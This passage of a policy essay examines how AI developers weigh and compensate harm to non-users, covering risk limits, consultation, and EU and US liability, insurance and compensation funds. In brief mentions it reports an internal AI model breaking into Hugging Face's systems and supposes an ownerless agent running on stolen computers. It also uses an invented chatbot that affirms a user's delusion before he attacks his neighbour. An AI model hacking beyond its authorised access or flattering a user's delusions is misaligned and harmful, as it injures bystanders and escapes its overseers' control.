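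A fixed baseline would prevent the gradual rise from going unnoticed, because a developer could no longer make a risk look small by comparing it with the risk it had created the year before. Anthropic already uses one for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, where the baseline is what a team could do with only the best AI models of 2023. A developer could do the same for fraud or sexual images, but it would need decent data from the baseline year, which may not exist, and the comparison would become harder to interpret as society changed.

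### The case for the current approach

Rules meant to prevent catastrophes mainly protect people who don't use AI. If a billion of the world's 8.2 billion people use it, about seven in eight victims of a pandemic that struck at random would be non-users. A company that spends most of its safety budget on preventing such a pandemic is therefore not ignoring non-users.

Anthropic thinks it can develop stronger safeguards by concentrating on a few threats than by analysing many more risks thinly. Other teams at the company work on child safety, self-harm, delusions and cyberattacks, and its usage policy covers everyday misuse. Some of that work probably protects more people in a typical year than the catastrophe rules do.

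A usage policy is a weak substitute for a release rule. It prohibits certain uses and gives the company grounds to ban a fraudster, but it doesn't set how many people can lose their savings before the company delays a model or withdraws a feature. Without such a number, staff who want a delay have to argue for it each time, usually against colleagues who have a launch date to meet.

Withholding a model can hurt outsiders as well. If defenders would have used it to find flaws in hospital software, a delay leaves patients exposed for longer. Anthropic makes a related argument that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest safeguards will set the pace. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic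 gave up that commitment mainly because of its argument about competition. Since February 2026, it has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

The argument about competition is strongest for dangers that any developer's model could create for everyone, and weaker for harm that depends on a company's own product. No competitor could have posted sexualised images directly under women's photographs on X, as Grok did, so blocking requests for such images would have protected many of the women whatever other companies did.

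Developers can also stop releasing models when they think it necessary. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In the accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. Those choices also affect who bears the risks.

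Pausing releases doesn't protect outsiders from models that a company uses internally. OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic also has a strong internal model, "Model 2", which it does not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In the same August report, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's risk reports do cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. Ziosi and colleagues write that, across the industry, much less is known about how companies decide to use a model internally than about how they decide to release one.

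### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot tried to limit misuse of Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cyberattack material from its training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%.

Whether this made the public safer depends on the baseline. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 9.5 points worse at hacking than the same model trained on everything, but 48 points better than its predecessor. The removal cancelled about a sixth of what the improvement would otherwise have been, so people exposed to cyberattacks probably face more risk from the new model than from the old one.

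The score is also only a rough guide to the danger. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and the model's chance of completing each step equals its test score. The unfiltered model would complete the whole attack 37% of the time (0.905¹⁰) and the filtered one 12% of the time (0.81¹⁰), a much bigger gap than the one between their scores. But if an attacker can try each step three times, the figures rise to 99% and 93%, and most of the protection disappears. A realistic estimate would need to account for how many times attackers can retry before someone notices.

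Removing the material from the training data makes particular sense for this model because Moonshot published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, on 4 November, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without Moonshot's filters or account monitoring, and Moonshot cannot recall the copies. Ziosi and colleagues report early evidence that filtering training data can robustly prevent models from learning complex technical subjects. An attacker could still try to teach the model the missing material, but that would take more skill than typing a request.

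Moonshot's customers, including people who use the model to test their own defences, lost some performance so that strangers would be safer. This shows that a developer can take outsiders into account even when no catastrophe threshold requires it. But the two scores don't show how many break-ins the change would prevent, or whether the remaining risk falls mostly on banks or on clinics. Moonshot could also have removed more material or kept the weights private. Outsiders would need an estimate of the harm under each option to judge whether Moonshot struck a fair balance.

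### Limits for each person

Other industries limit the risk to each individual as well as the total. For commercial rocket launches, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) caps the expected number of deaths and serious injuries among the public at 1 in 10,000 per launch, and the risk to any member of the public at 1 in a million. The people on board don't count towards either limit, and workers at neighbouring launch sites have looser ones. The strictest limits therefore protect people who have no part in the activity.

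The UK's Health and Safety Executive follows a similar principle in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It sets the highest tolerable annual risk of death at 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom others impose a risk. Koessler and colleagues give the example of US oil and gas sites, which must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals or prisons to protect vulnerable people.

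An AI developer could adopt both kinds of limit. For the AI agent in the previous section, a cap of 1 in 1,000 on each outsider's chance of a serious loss would allow a 1 in 10,000 risk to each of 10 million people, but it would rule out a 1 in 10 risk to each of 10,000 clinic owners, even though the expected number of victims is the same.

Rocket engineers can calculate where debris is likely to fall, but no one can predict with similar accuracy whom a chatbot's harmful answers will affect. A limit on the risk from each launch also lets risk add up, because someone who lives near a busy launch site faces it again and again. An annual limit for all of a developer's products would work better.

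### Saying who would be harmed

A developer could publish a breakdown of expected harm before releasing a model. The table uses invented numbers to show what this might look like for an AI agent.

| Group | People | Serious losses expected each year | Risk per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 200 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Owners of clinics with an old booking system | 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 100 |
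| Other non-users | 300 million | 300 | 1 in 1 million |
| **Total** | **About 400 million** | **600** | **About 1 in 670,000** |

Clinic owners face a risk 5,000 times as high as users do, although the agent appears to pose a small risk to everyone if judged only by the table's bottom row. The developer could cut the total risk by a sixth by stopping the agent from connecting to the old booking system until the fault is fixed. This would inconvenience very few users.

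US companies that hold large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals already do something similar. They must model a worst-case release, estimate how many people live within reach of it, and note any schools, hospitals and prisons in the area. Drug companies applying for US approval must break down safety results by sex, age and race, because an average can hide a danger to one group.

Medicine also has a precedent for counting bystanders. The oral polio vaccine contains a weakened live virus that can spread from a vaccinated child to other people. In the United States it paralysed about eight people a year, including some who had only been in contact with a vaccinated child. Once natural polio had disappeared from the country, health officials judged this risk too high and in 2000 moved entirely to an injected vaccine, which costs more but cannot cause polio.

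The main objection to a breakdown is that it would be largely guesswork. Incident databases are incomplete, and people use a general-purpose model in ways its developer never considered. Companies would also be tempted to report low numbers, a problem Koessler and colleagues raise about risk thresholds in general. Wide ranges would be more honest than single figures, and a developer that knew too little to give even a range could say so. Regulators could then compare the forecast with what happened after release. A company that predicted 100 victims and caused 5,000 would have to explain the difference, and would find it harder to get its next forecast accepted.

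Mentioning clinics with an old booking system would also show attackers where to look. The developer could withhold such details until the clinics had fixed the fault, as with reports of intrusions.

### Asking the people at risk

People exposed to a risk often know things a developer doesn't. A charity that supports victims of image abuse could probably have predicted what would happen when X let anyone ask Grok to alter a stranger's photograph. A hospital technician could say which systems nobody has updated for ten years.

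Standards bodies already recommend this kind of consultation. Ziosi and colleagues describe an engineering standard whose example for driverless cars lists pedestrians and disability advocates as well as drivers. But they find that methods for involving affected people are still limited or little used, and that organisations struggle to turn what they hear into decisions.

Regulators have consulted the public about other dangerous technologies. EU law on major chemical hazards lets people comment on plans for new sites before authorities decide. Koessler and colleagues note that the US nuclear regulator consulted the public when it set its safety goals. The people at risk are harder to identify for an AI model than for a plant with neighbours, because nobody knows in advance whose face a user will choose to fake. An AI developer would have to consult organisations that represent likely victims,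 and some groups have no such organisation.

A charity can comment on a feature that edits strangers' photographs without knowing how the model works. It needs to know only what the feature does, which reduces the problem of secrecy. The developer could consult once for each type of feature, and again when something important changed, rather than for every release.

A rule could require the developer to publish the objections and its reply, and to name the person who accepted the remaining risk. This would be more practical than giving every group a veto, which would block almost any product. The developer could still ignore good advice, but it could no longer claim that a harm was unforeseeable if a charity had warned it in writing.

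Even with good consultation, a developer has an incentive to set a generous risk limit, because it earns money from the release while others bear much of the risk. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in aviation, the FAA, not the companies, decides what rate of catastrophic accidents is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds for AI too. Similarly, for its industry-wide recommendations, Anthropic would prefer third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

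## Who pays after the harm, and could the cost be moved?

The victim of a safeguard failure usually pays first, and the cost moves to an AI company only if someone can prove a claim against it, which is hard for bystanders in the United States. New European rules, which cover products marketed from 9 December 2026, will help people who are injured but not those who lose their savings to fraud. Compulsory insurance or a shared fund could move more of the cost to developers, though neither would cover every victim.

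### How a loss moves

A stabbing victim loses wages at once, while a health insurer or the state pays the hospital. The insurer can then seek repayment from whoever is legally responsible, and the cost may pass through other insurers and suppliers before it reaches shareholders, customers or policyholders. Each step takes legal work, and if one fails, the loss stays with whoever bears it at that point.

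A user who commits a crime with an AI system can rarely pay for the damage, and household insurance generally excludes deliberate harm, so victims often turn to the developer for compensation.

### What a claimant has to prove

Most injury claims rest on negligence, which means carelessness. The claimant has to prove four things:

1. The company owed them a duty of care.
2. It took less care than a reasonable company would have.
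3. This failure caused the harm.
4. The harm is of a kind for which courts award damages.

American judges sometimes settle the second point by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose an AI agent causes 100 losses a year of $100,000 each. One filter costs $2 million a year and would prevent 60 of them, worth $6 million. A second costs $5 million a year and would prevent another 30, worth $3 million. A reasonable company would buy only the first filter, and 40 people a year would still lose $100,000 each.

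The company took reasonable care, so under negligence those 40 people bear the whole $4 million. Negligence leaves residual risk with the victims whenever the developer has taken such care. Under strict liability, the company pays however careful it was. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places is responsible for anyone the animal hurts.

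Strict liability would not make this agent safer, because paying $3 million in claims is cheaper than buying the second filter, but it would raise the cost of selling the agent. The company might then charge more or withdraw the agent from its most dangerous uses. A careful company has no such reason to cut back under negligence, because it would not owe the claims.

American courts apply strict liability to a few "ultrahazardous" activities, such as blasting with explosives. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that advanced AI belongs among them because nobody can fully remove the risk it creates for digital infrastructure. Courts also consider how common an activity is, which counts against including chatbots that hundreds of millions of people use. The argument is stronger for testing a model's hacking skills with its safeguards off, which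 only a few companies do.

A claimant can also argue that the product had a design defect, which in many states requires showing that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. This claim concerns the product rather than the company's conduct, but comparing designs raises many of the same questions about cost. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product.

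#### When a criminal comes between

A developer can argue that a user's deliberate crime was the real cause of the harm, which lawyers call a superseding cause. This defence often works, but it is much weaker if the risk of such a crime was the reason the developer had to take care.

In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers raced to find the disc jockey, and one forced another driver off the road, killing him. The California Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the station because its contest made reckless driving likely. The driver who died was not taking part in the contest, so his position was similar to that of a bystander harmed by a chatbot's user.

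A developer that tests its models for fraud will struggle to argue that fraud was unforeseeable. But the claimant must show that a better safeguard would have prevented this crime. If the criminal could have switched to another model within minutes, a court may find that the safeguard's failure made no difference.

### Users and bystanders

Users accept terms of service that can limit what they recover if they are later harmed. OpenAI's consumer terms have capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months, and have sent most American disputes to private arbitration. Courts may refuse to apply such a cap to a serious injury, and children can often cancel a contract, but the user or their family then has to dispute the terms before a court or arbitrator considers the harm.

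Business terms can also leave losses with the customer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes its clients bear the losses their own AI agents cause.

Bystanders signed nothing, so neither the cap nor the arbitration clause binds them, and a court cannot reduce their damages on the ground that they misused the product. But they don't have the conversation records and may not know which system the user had. They may also have to persuade a court that the developer owed them a duty, which is much less clear for a stranger than for a paying customer.

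### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. It explicitly counts software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. Any natural person can bring a claim, whether or not they bought or used the product.

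| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Death or physical injury | Yes |
| Psychological harm that doctors recognise | Yes |
| Damage to private property | Yes, except to the product itself |
| Destroyed personal files | Yes, if the loss costs the owner money |
| Savings sent to a fraudster | No, because this is purely financial loss |
| Invasion of privacy, or discrimination | Not by itself |
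| A company's losses, or data used for work | No |

A woman shown in a faked sexual image therefore has no claim under the directive for the image itself, but she may have one if it causes depression that a doctor diagnoses. Someone who loses their life savings to a scam that uses a cloned voice has no claim under it, although other laws may help. A company can't claim for its own losses, but a health insurer that has paid for someone's treatment can take over that person's claim.

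A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider foreseeable misuse, including children's behavior, and a warning cannot make an unsafe product safe. But releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective. OpenAI's test scores for difficult mental health conversations improved greatly between August and October 2025, but under this rule that improvement alone would not show that the August model was defective.

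#### Help with proof

Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the European Union's directive makes this easier. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence. If the company does not, the court presumes that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, without explaining how a neural network works, and the company then has to disprove it.

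Under the directive, if a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. A bystander injured by a criminal user therefore avoids much of the American argument about superseding causes. No contract can limit what the manufacturer owes an injured person, so a $100 cap in the terms of service would not affect a user's claim.

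#### What the directive leaves out

The largest uncertainty for chatbots is whether courts will treat a harmful answer as information, which is not a product, or as a defect in the software. In a 2021 case, an Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. The EU's highest court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue the same about a chatbot's medical advice. The patient could reply that the newspaper only carried the text, while the AI system produced it, so the fault lies in how the software works. No court has yet decided this under the new rules.

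Other gaps concern how a model reaches people:

- **Testing.** A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that it never placed the product on the EU market or put it into service there. This would probably exclude the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. Hugging Face, as a company, couldn't claim anyway.
- **Free software.** Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt. A business that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.
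- **Undiscoverable defects.** A manufacturer can usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Countries may restrict this defence.
- **Older models.** The old rules still apply to products already on the market. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a later update may bring a product under the new ones, but the directive's text requires the change to be substantial.

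National parliaments also have to write the directive into their own law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so with less than four months to go, and that five countries had made no known public progress. *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its law in October. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament on 4 December. If a country is late, people there may have to rely on older national law or sue their government for the delay, because they generally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company.

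A second directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have covered some of the remaining gaps by making claims based on carelessness easier to prove, including claims by businesses. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a parliamentary debate in October in which Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But that act mainly sets rules for companies' conduct and lets regulators fine them, which doesn't compensate the person who was hurt.

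### The position in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI, so most claims depend on each state's ordinary injury law. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) reports that Congress has also not overridden the states' own AI laws. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability. Some legal experts told the Associated Press that prosecutors would face a very high burden for now, because there is no evidence that anyone designed the models to break into other networks (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*).

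Section 230, a federal law passed in 1996, could protect developers. It shields websites from liability for what other people post. Courts have not settled whether it also covers text that a company's own model generates, though the two politicians who wrote the law have said it does not.

Some states have gone further, but often without giving victims anything they can use. California bars defendants from blaming an autonomous AI, but a claimant must still prove causation and either carelessness or a defect. Penalties under the state's frontier AI law, SB 53, go to the state. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026, before the original law's main duties had taken effect. Gaikwad and colleagues found the same problem in North Carolina's rules for its own AI systems. They distinguish a duty that binds an agency from a right that an affected person can invoke, a distinction that applies equally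 well to duties on companies.

Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*). A harder problem is that corporate liability doesn't cover an agent with no owner (Lopez, 2026, *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*). If someone releases an agent anonymously and it keeps running on stolen computers, its victims have nobody to sue.

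### One attack under two sets of rules

An invented case shows how much the rules matter. A man spends months telling a chatbot that his neighbour, Anna, is poisoning him, and the chatbot agrees. He attacks her. Her health insurer pays $120,000 for her treatment. She also loses $100,000 in earnings and suffers pain that a court would value at $80,000. The attacker has no money.

In an American state, Anna would have to prove at least three things to win: that the developer owed her a duty, that a safer design would have prevented the attack, and that the crime did not break the causal link between the developer's conduct and her harm. If she had a 50% chance on each, she would win 12.5% of the time. Under the directive, the developer couldn't use the crime to reduce its liability, and Anna would have help proving her case. If she had a 50% chance of persuading the court that the chatbot's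 answers are not mere information, and a 70% chance of proving the rest, she would win 35% of the time.

| Outcome | Anna bears | Health insurer bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody sues, or the claim fails | $180,000 | $120,000 | $0 |
| American claim succeeds | $60,000 | $0 | $300,000 |
| European claim succeeds | $0 | $0 | $300,000 |
| European claim succeeds, but the developer is insolvent and pays 10% | $162,000 | $108,000 | $30,000 |

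If Anna wins in an American court, she still bears $60,000 because her lawyer takes a typical fee of one third of her $180,000. In much of Europe, the loser pays most of the winner's legal costs, which helps Anna if she wins but might deter her from suing. The table leaves out other legal costs and assumes that the health insurer recovers everything it paid.

On average, the solvent developer would pay $37,500 under the American rules and $105,000 under the European ones. Even the European rules would leave about two-thirds of the expected loss with Anna and her insurer. If she won, a developer with 10 million subscribers could recover the $300,000 by charging each of them three cents.

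Whether a victim is compensated can depend more on the kind of harm than on the country. If the neighbour had used the chatbot to trick Anna out of $180,000, she could recover nothing under the directive, and American product liability law generally doesn't cover purely financial losses either.

### What insurers cover

Many ordinary business policies do not mention AI, so a company may find out whether it is covered only when it makes a claim. Insurers have begun to remove this ambiguity, often by excluding AI. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wordings many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, had already drafted a broader exclusion for some of its other business policies.

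Specialist firms also sell cover. In 2025, Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay for certain losses when an AI tool makes errors. These policies protect businesses that use AI and also help victims, because an insured business is more likely to be able to pay them.

*Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a German press release for insurance brokers, warns that under the European rules businesses may face new liabilities that their existing policies don't cover. The warning may help to sell insurance, so it is weak evidence of how common such gaps in coverage are.

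Insurers are cautious partly because one faulty model can harm many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 clinics, each with a 1% chance a year of a $500,000 loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer will usually pay between 80 and 120 claims a year, or $40 million to $60 million. If all the clinics use the same model and fail together, it will pay nothing in most years but has a 1% chance each year of paying $5 billion. The average is $50 million a year either way, but only a very large insurer could survive a $5 billion payout.

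Insurers also lack data on past losses. Researchers searched company filings for 307 AI incidents and found only four specifically identified. This doesn't prove that companies hid the other 303, because listed companies have to tell investors about matters significant to the business, and an incident that ruins one person's life may cost a large company almost nothing. But the gap means insurers cannot use filings to work out how often AI causes losses or how large those losses are.

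### When the developer cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court could award. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, argues that every frontier developer is judgment-proof against a large enough catastrophe. The table compares the estimates Friedman cites for two past disasters with some indications of what AI companies can pay.

| | Amount |
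|---|---|
| Winning bid for Character.AI's app, brand and models, 2026 | $32 million |
| Anthropic's settlement with authors over pirated books, 2025 | $1.5 billion |
| Profit of Google's parent company, Alphabet, in 2024 | $100 billion |
| Damage from Hurricane Katrina | $125 billion |
| Cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States | $16 trillion |

Developers differ greatly in how much harm they could pay for. At its 2024 rate of profit, Alphabet could cover a disaster on the scale of Hurricane Katrina in 15 months, but a pandemic would take 160 years. Insurance adds little at this scale. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower.

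The problem affects safety as well as compensation. Suppose a company worth $10 billion could spend $50 million a year on a safeguard that cuts the annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The safeguard would save society an expected $900 million a year. But the company can't lose more than its $10 billion, so its own expected saving is only $9 million a year. If it cares only about money, it won't buy the safeguard.

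Even ordinary injuries can expose the problem at a small company. Character.AI's maker told the bankruptcy court that high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" had contributed to its inability to support the business, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The company was also losing a lot of cash, according to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026), so lawsuits were not the only cause.

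In an American bankruptcy, lenders with a claim on specific assets are paid first, then the costs of the case, and injured people usually share what is left with other creditors. If a company's assets sold for $32 million and $20 million remained after those first payments, creditors with $200 million of claims would get 10 cents per dollar. The buyer can usually take the assets free of most old claims, so a product can keep earning money for a new owner while the people it harmed receive very little.

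The EU's directive allows countries to compensate victims whose manufacturer is insolvent, preferably without using public money, but it doesn't require them to.

### Ways to move the cost

#### Broader liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should treat the development of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous and apply strict liability. For disasters too large for anyone to compensate, Weil proposes collecting the money before they happen, through extra damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger.

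Suppose an AI agent causes $1 million of damage in a way that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe was $100 million, so the company would pay $101 million in total. This gives the company a reason to prevent disasters that would bankrupt it.

The 1 in 10,000 estimate is the weak point, because nobody can measure such a probability well. A jury that chose 1 in 1,000 instead would make the extra damages ten times larger. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and here they would be 100 times the compensation. Legislation might define the extra payment differently, but courts could still strike it down.

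#### Shared liability among developers

Friedman would make the other frontier developers pay when one of them causes a catastrophe it can't afford. Each company's share would depend on how risky it is. The proposal follows the American system in which insurance companies cover the claims of a competitor that fails. American nuclear reactor operators have a similar arrangement. If an accident costs more than a plant's own insurance covers, all of them contribute to a pool of about $16 billion.

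Victims would have more companies to collect from. Developers would have a reason to watch each other and share safety tools, and they know far more than regulators about how rivals' models might fail. To discourage a company from taking risks that its competitors would pay for, Friedman suggests that the others should normally pay only after it has exhausted its own money. They might pay sooner to keep the company in business if its collapse would interrupt important safety work or let a less careful owner buy its models.

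Measuring each developer's riskiness would be difficult. Friedman suggests a formula based on inputs such as computing power, model size and AI revenue, but these measure a company's scale, not the quality of its safeguards. A large, careful developer could owe more than a small, reckless one. Foreign developers might stay outside the scheme, and even the whole industry couldn't pay for another pandemic.

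As Friedman acknowledges, the scheme also depends on the underlying law. If courts rarely find the first company liable, the others face little risk of having to pay. The scheme would therefore do nothing for someone like Anna, who may be unable to prove her claim against a developer that can afford to pay.

#### Compulsory insurance

Governments could require developers to carry insurance, as most require drivers to. A victim could then collect even if the company failed, and a developer with poor safeguards would pay a higher premium. A company that no insurer would cover could not release its model.

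This gives insurers a lot of influence over safety, which they may not use well. Abraham and Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often do little to reduce their customers' risks, partly because competitors can benefit from an insurer's research on reducing risk without paying for it. The lack of data on AI losses also makes it harder to set accurate premiums. A legal minimum for coverage would have to stay within what insurers can offer, so it could cover an attack that injures a few people but not a pandemic.

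#### No-fault funds

A fund can pay victims without requiring proof that anyone was careless. The United States created one for vaccine injuries in 1986, after lawsuits had driven several manufacturers out of the market. The fund gets its money from a tax of 75 cents a dose for each disease a vaccine prevents, and has paid out more than $5 billion.

An AI fund could help people who have no chance in court because they don't know which system harmed them. A fraud victim might only have to show that the voice on the phone was fake. If the industry had revenue of $100 billion a year, a levy of 0.1% would raise $100 million, enough to pay 1,000 people $100,000 each.

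But a fund has to decide what counts as harm from AI, which is much harder for a suicide after months of conversation than for a known reaction to a vaccine. A flat levy also charges careful and careless developers the same rate. The fund could charge more to companies whose products caused more claims, but only when it knew which product was involved. If the fund came with a ban on lawsuits, families would also lose the right to see a company's records, which is how much of the evidence about chatbots has become public.

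#### Immunity for audited developers

Some proposals would reduce liability for developers that pass an outside inspection. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier AI* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball suggested that government-licensed private bodies could certify developers. Certified developers would be protected from claims over other people's misuse of their models. A California bill from the same year, SB 813, proposed a similar exchange.

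Developers would have a strong reason to accept audits, and clear standards might improve safety more than unpredictable jury verdicts would. But bystanders would bear most of the cost, because they are usually harmed by somebody else's misuse. Developers would also prefer the most lenient certifier, so the government would have to oversee the certifiers.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a high-risk medical device blocks most claims under state law that its design was unsafe. A patient injured by an approved device may therefore receive nothing from its maker. A milder rule for AI would either treat a passed audit as evidence of reasonable care, which the victim could try to rebut, or combine immunity with a compensation fund.

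### Objections to more liability

One objection to making developers pay for all the harm is that they would withhold useful products. Developers collect only part of the benefit their products create. For example, a cheaper medical diagnosis may be worth far more to a patient than the patient pays. Suppose a product brings society $500 million of benefit and causes $100 million of harm, while the developer earns a profit of $80 million. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would lose $20 million and withdraw the product, and society would lose a net benefit of $400 million. This can happen, as it did when vaccine manufacturers left the market in the 1980s. A fund financed partly by taxpayers could keep such a product available and still pay the injured, though the developer would then have less reason to reduce the harm.

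More liability could also favour large firms. A $20 million insurance premium is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% for one that earns $100 million. Kahn's article warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI and push developers into competing with their own customers, presumably because a developer that must pay for a customer's mistakes may prefer to run the service itself. Exempting small firms would avoid some of this, but they are also the least able to pay, so the cost would fall back on their victims. A premium that depends on what a model can do would be fairer than a flat charge.

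Better liability law would not help many victims, because most injured people don't sue. Localio and colleagues (1991) compared medical records with malpractice claims in New York and estimated that fewer than 2% of negligent injuries led to a claim. People harmed by a chatbot may be even less likely to know they have a claim. A company that pays for only 2% of the injuries it causes has little financial reason to prevent the rest.

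People abroad have the least chance of being compensated. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, an American judge sent the victims' lawsuits back to India. The company settled there for $470 million in 1989. A fraud victim in Malawi would have to find a court with power over a developer in California, pay a lawyer, and probably enforce the judgment overseas, and the loss might be smaller than the first legal bill. A fund could accept such claims online without a trial, but the countries whose companies paid into it would first have to agree that foreigners could claim.
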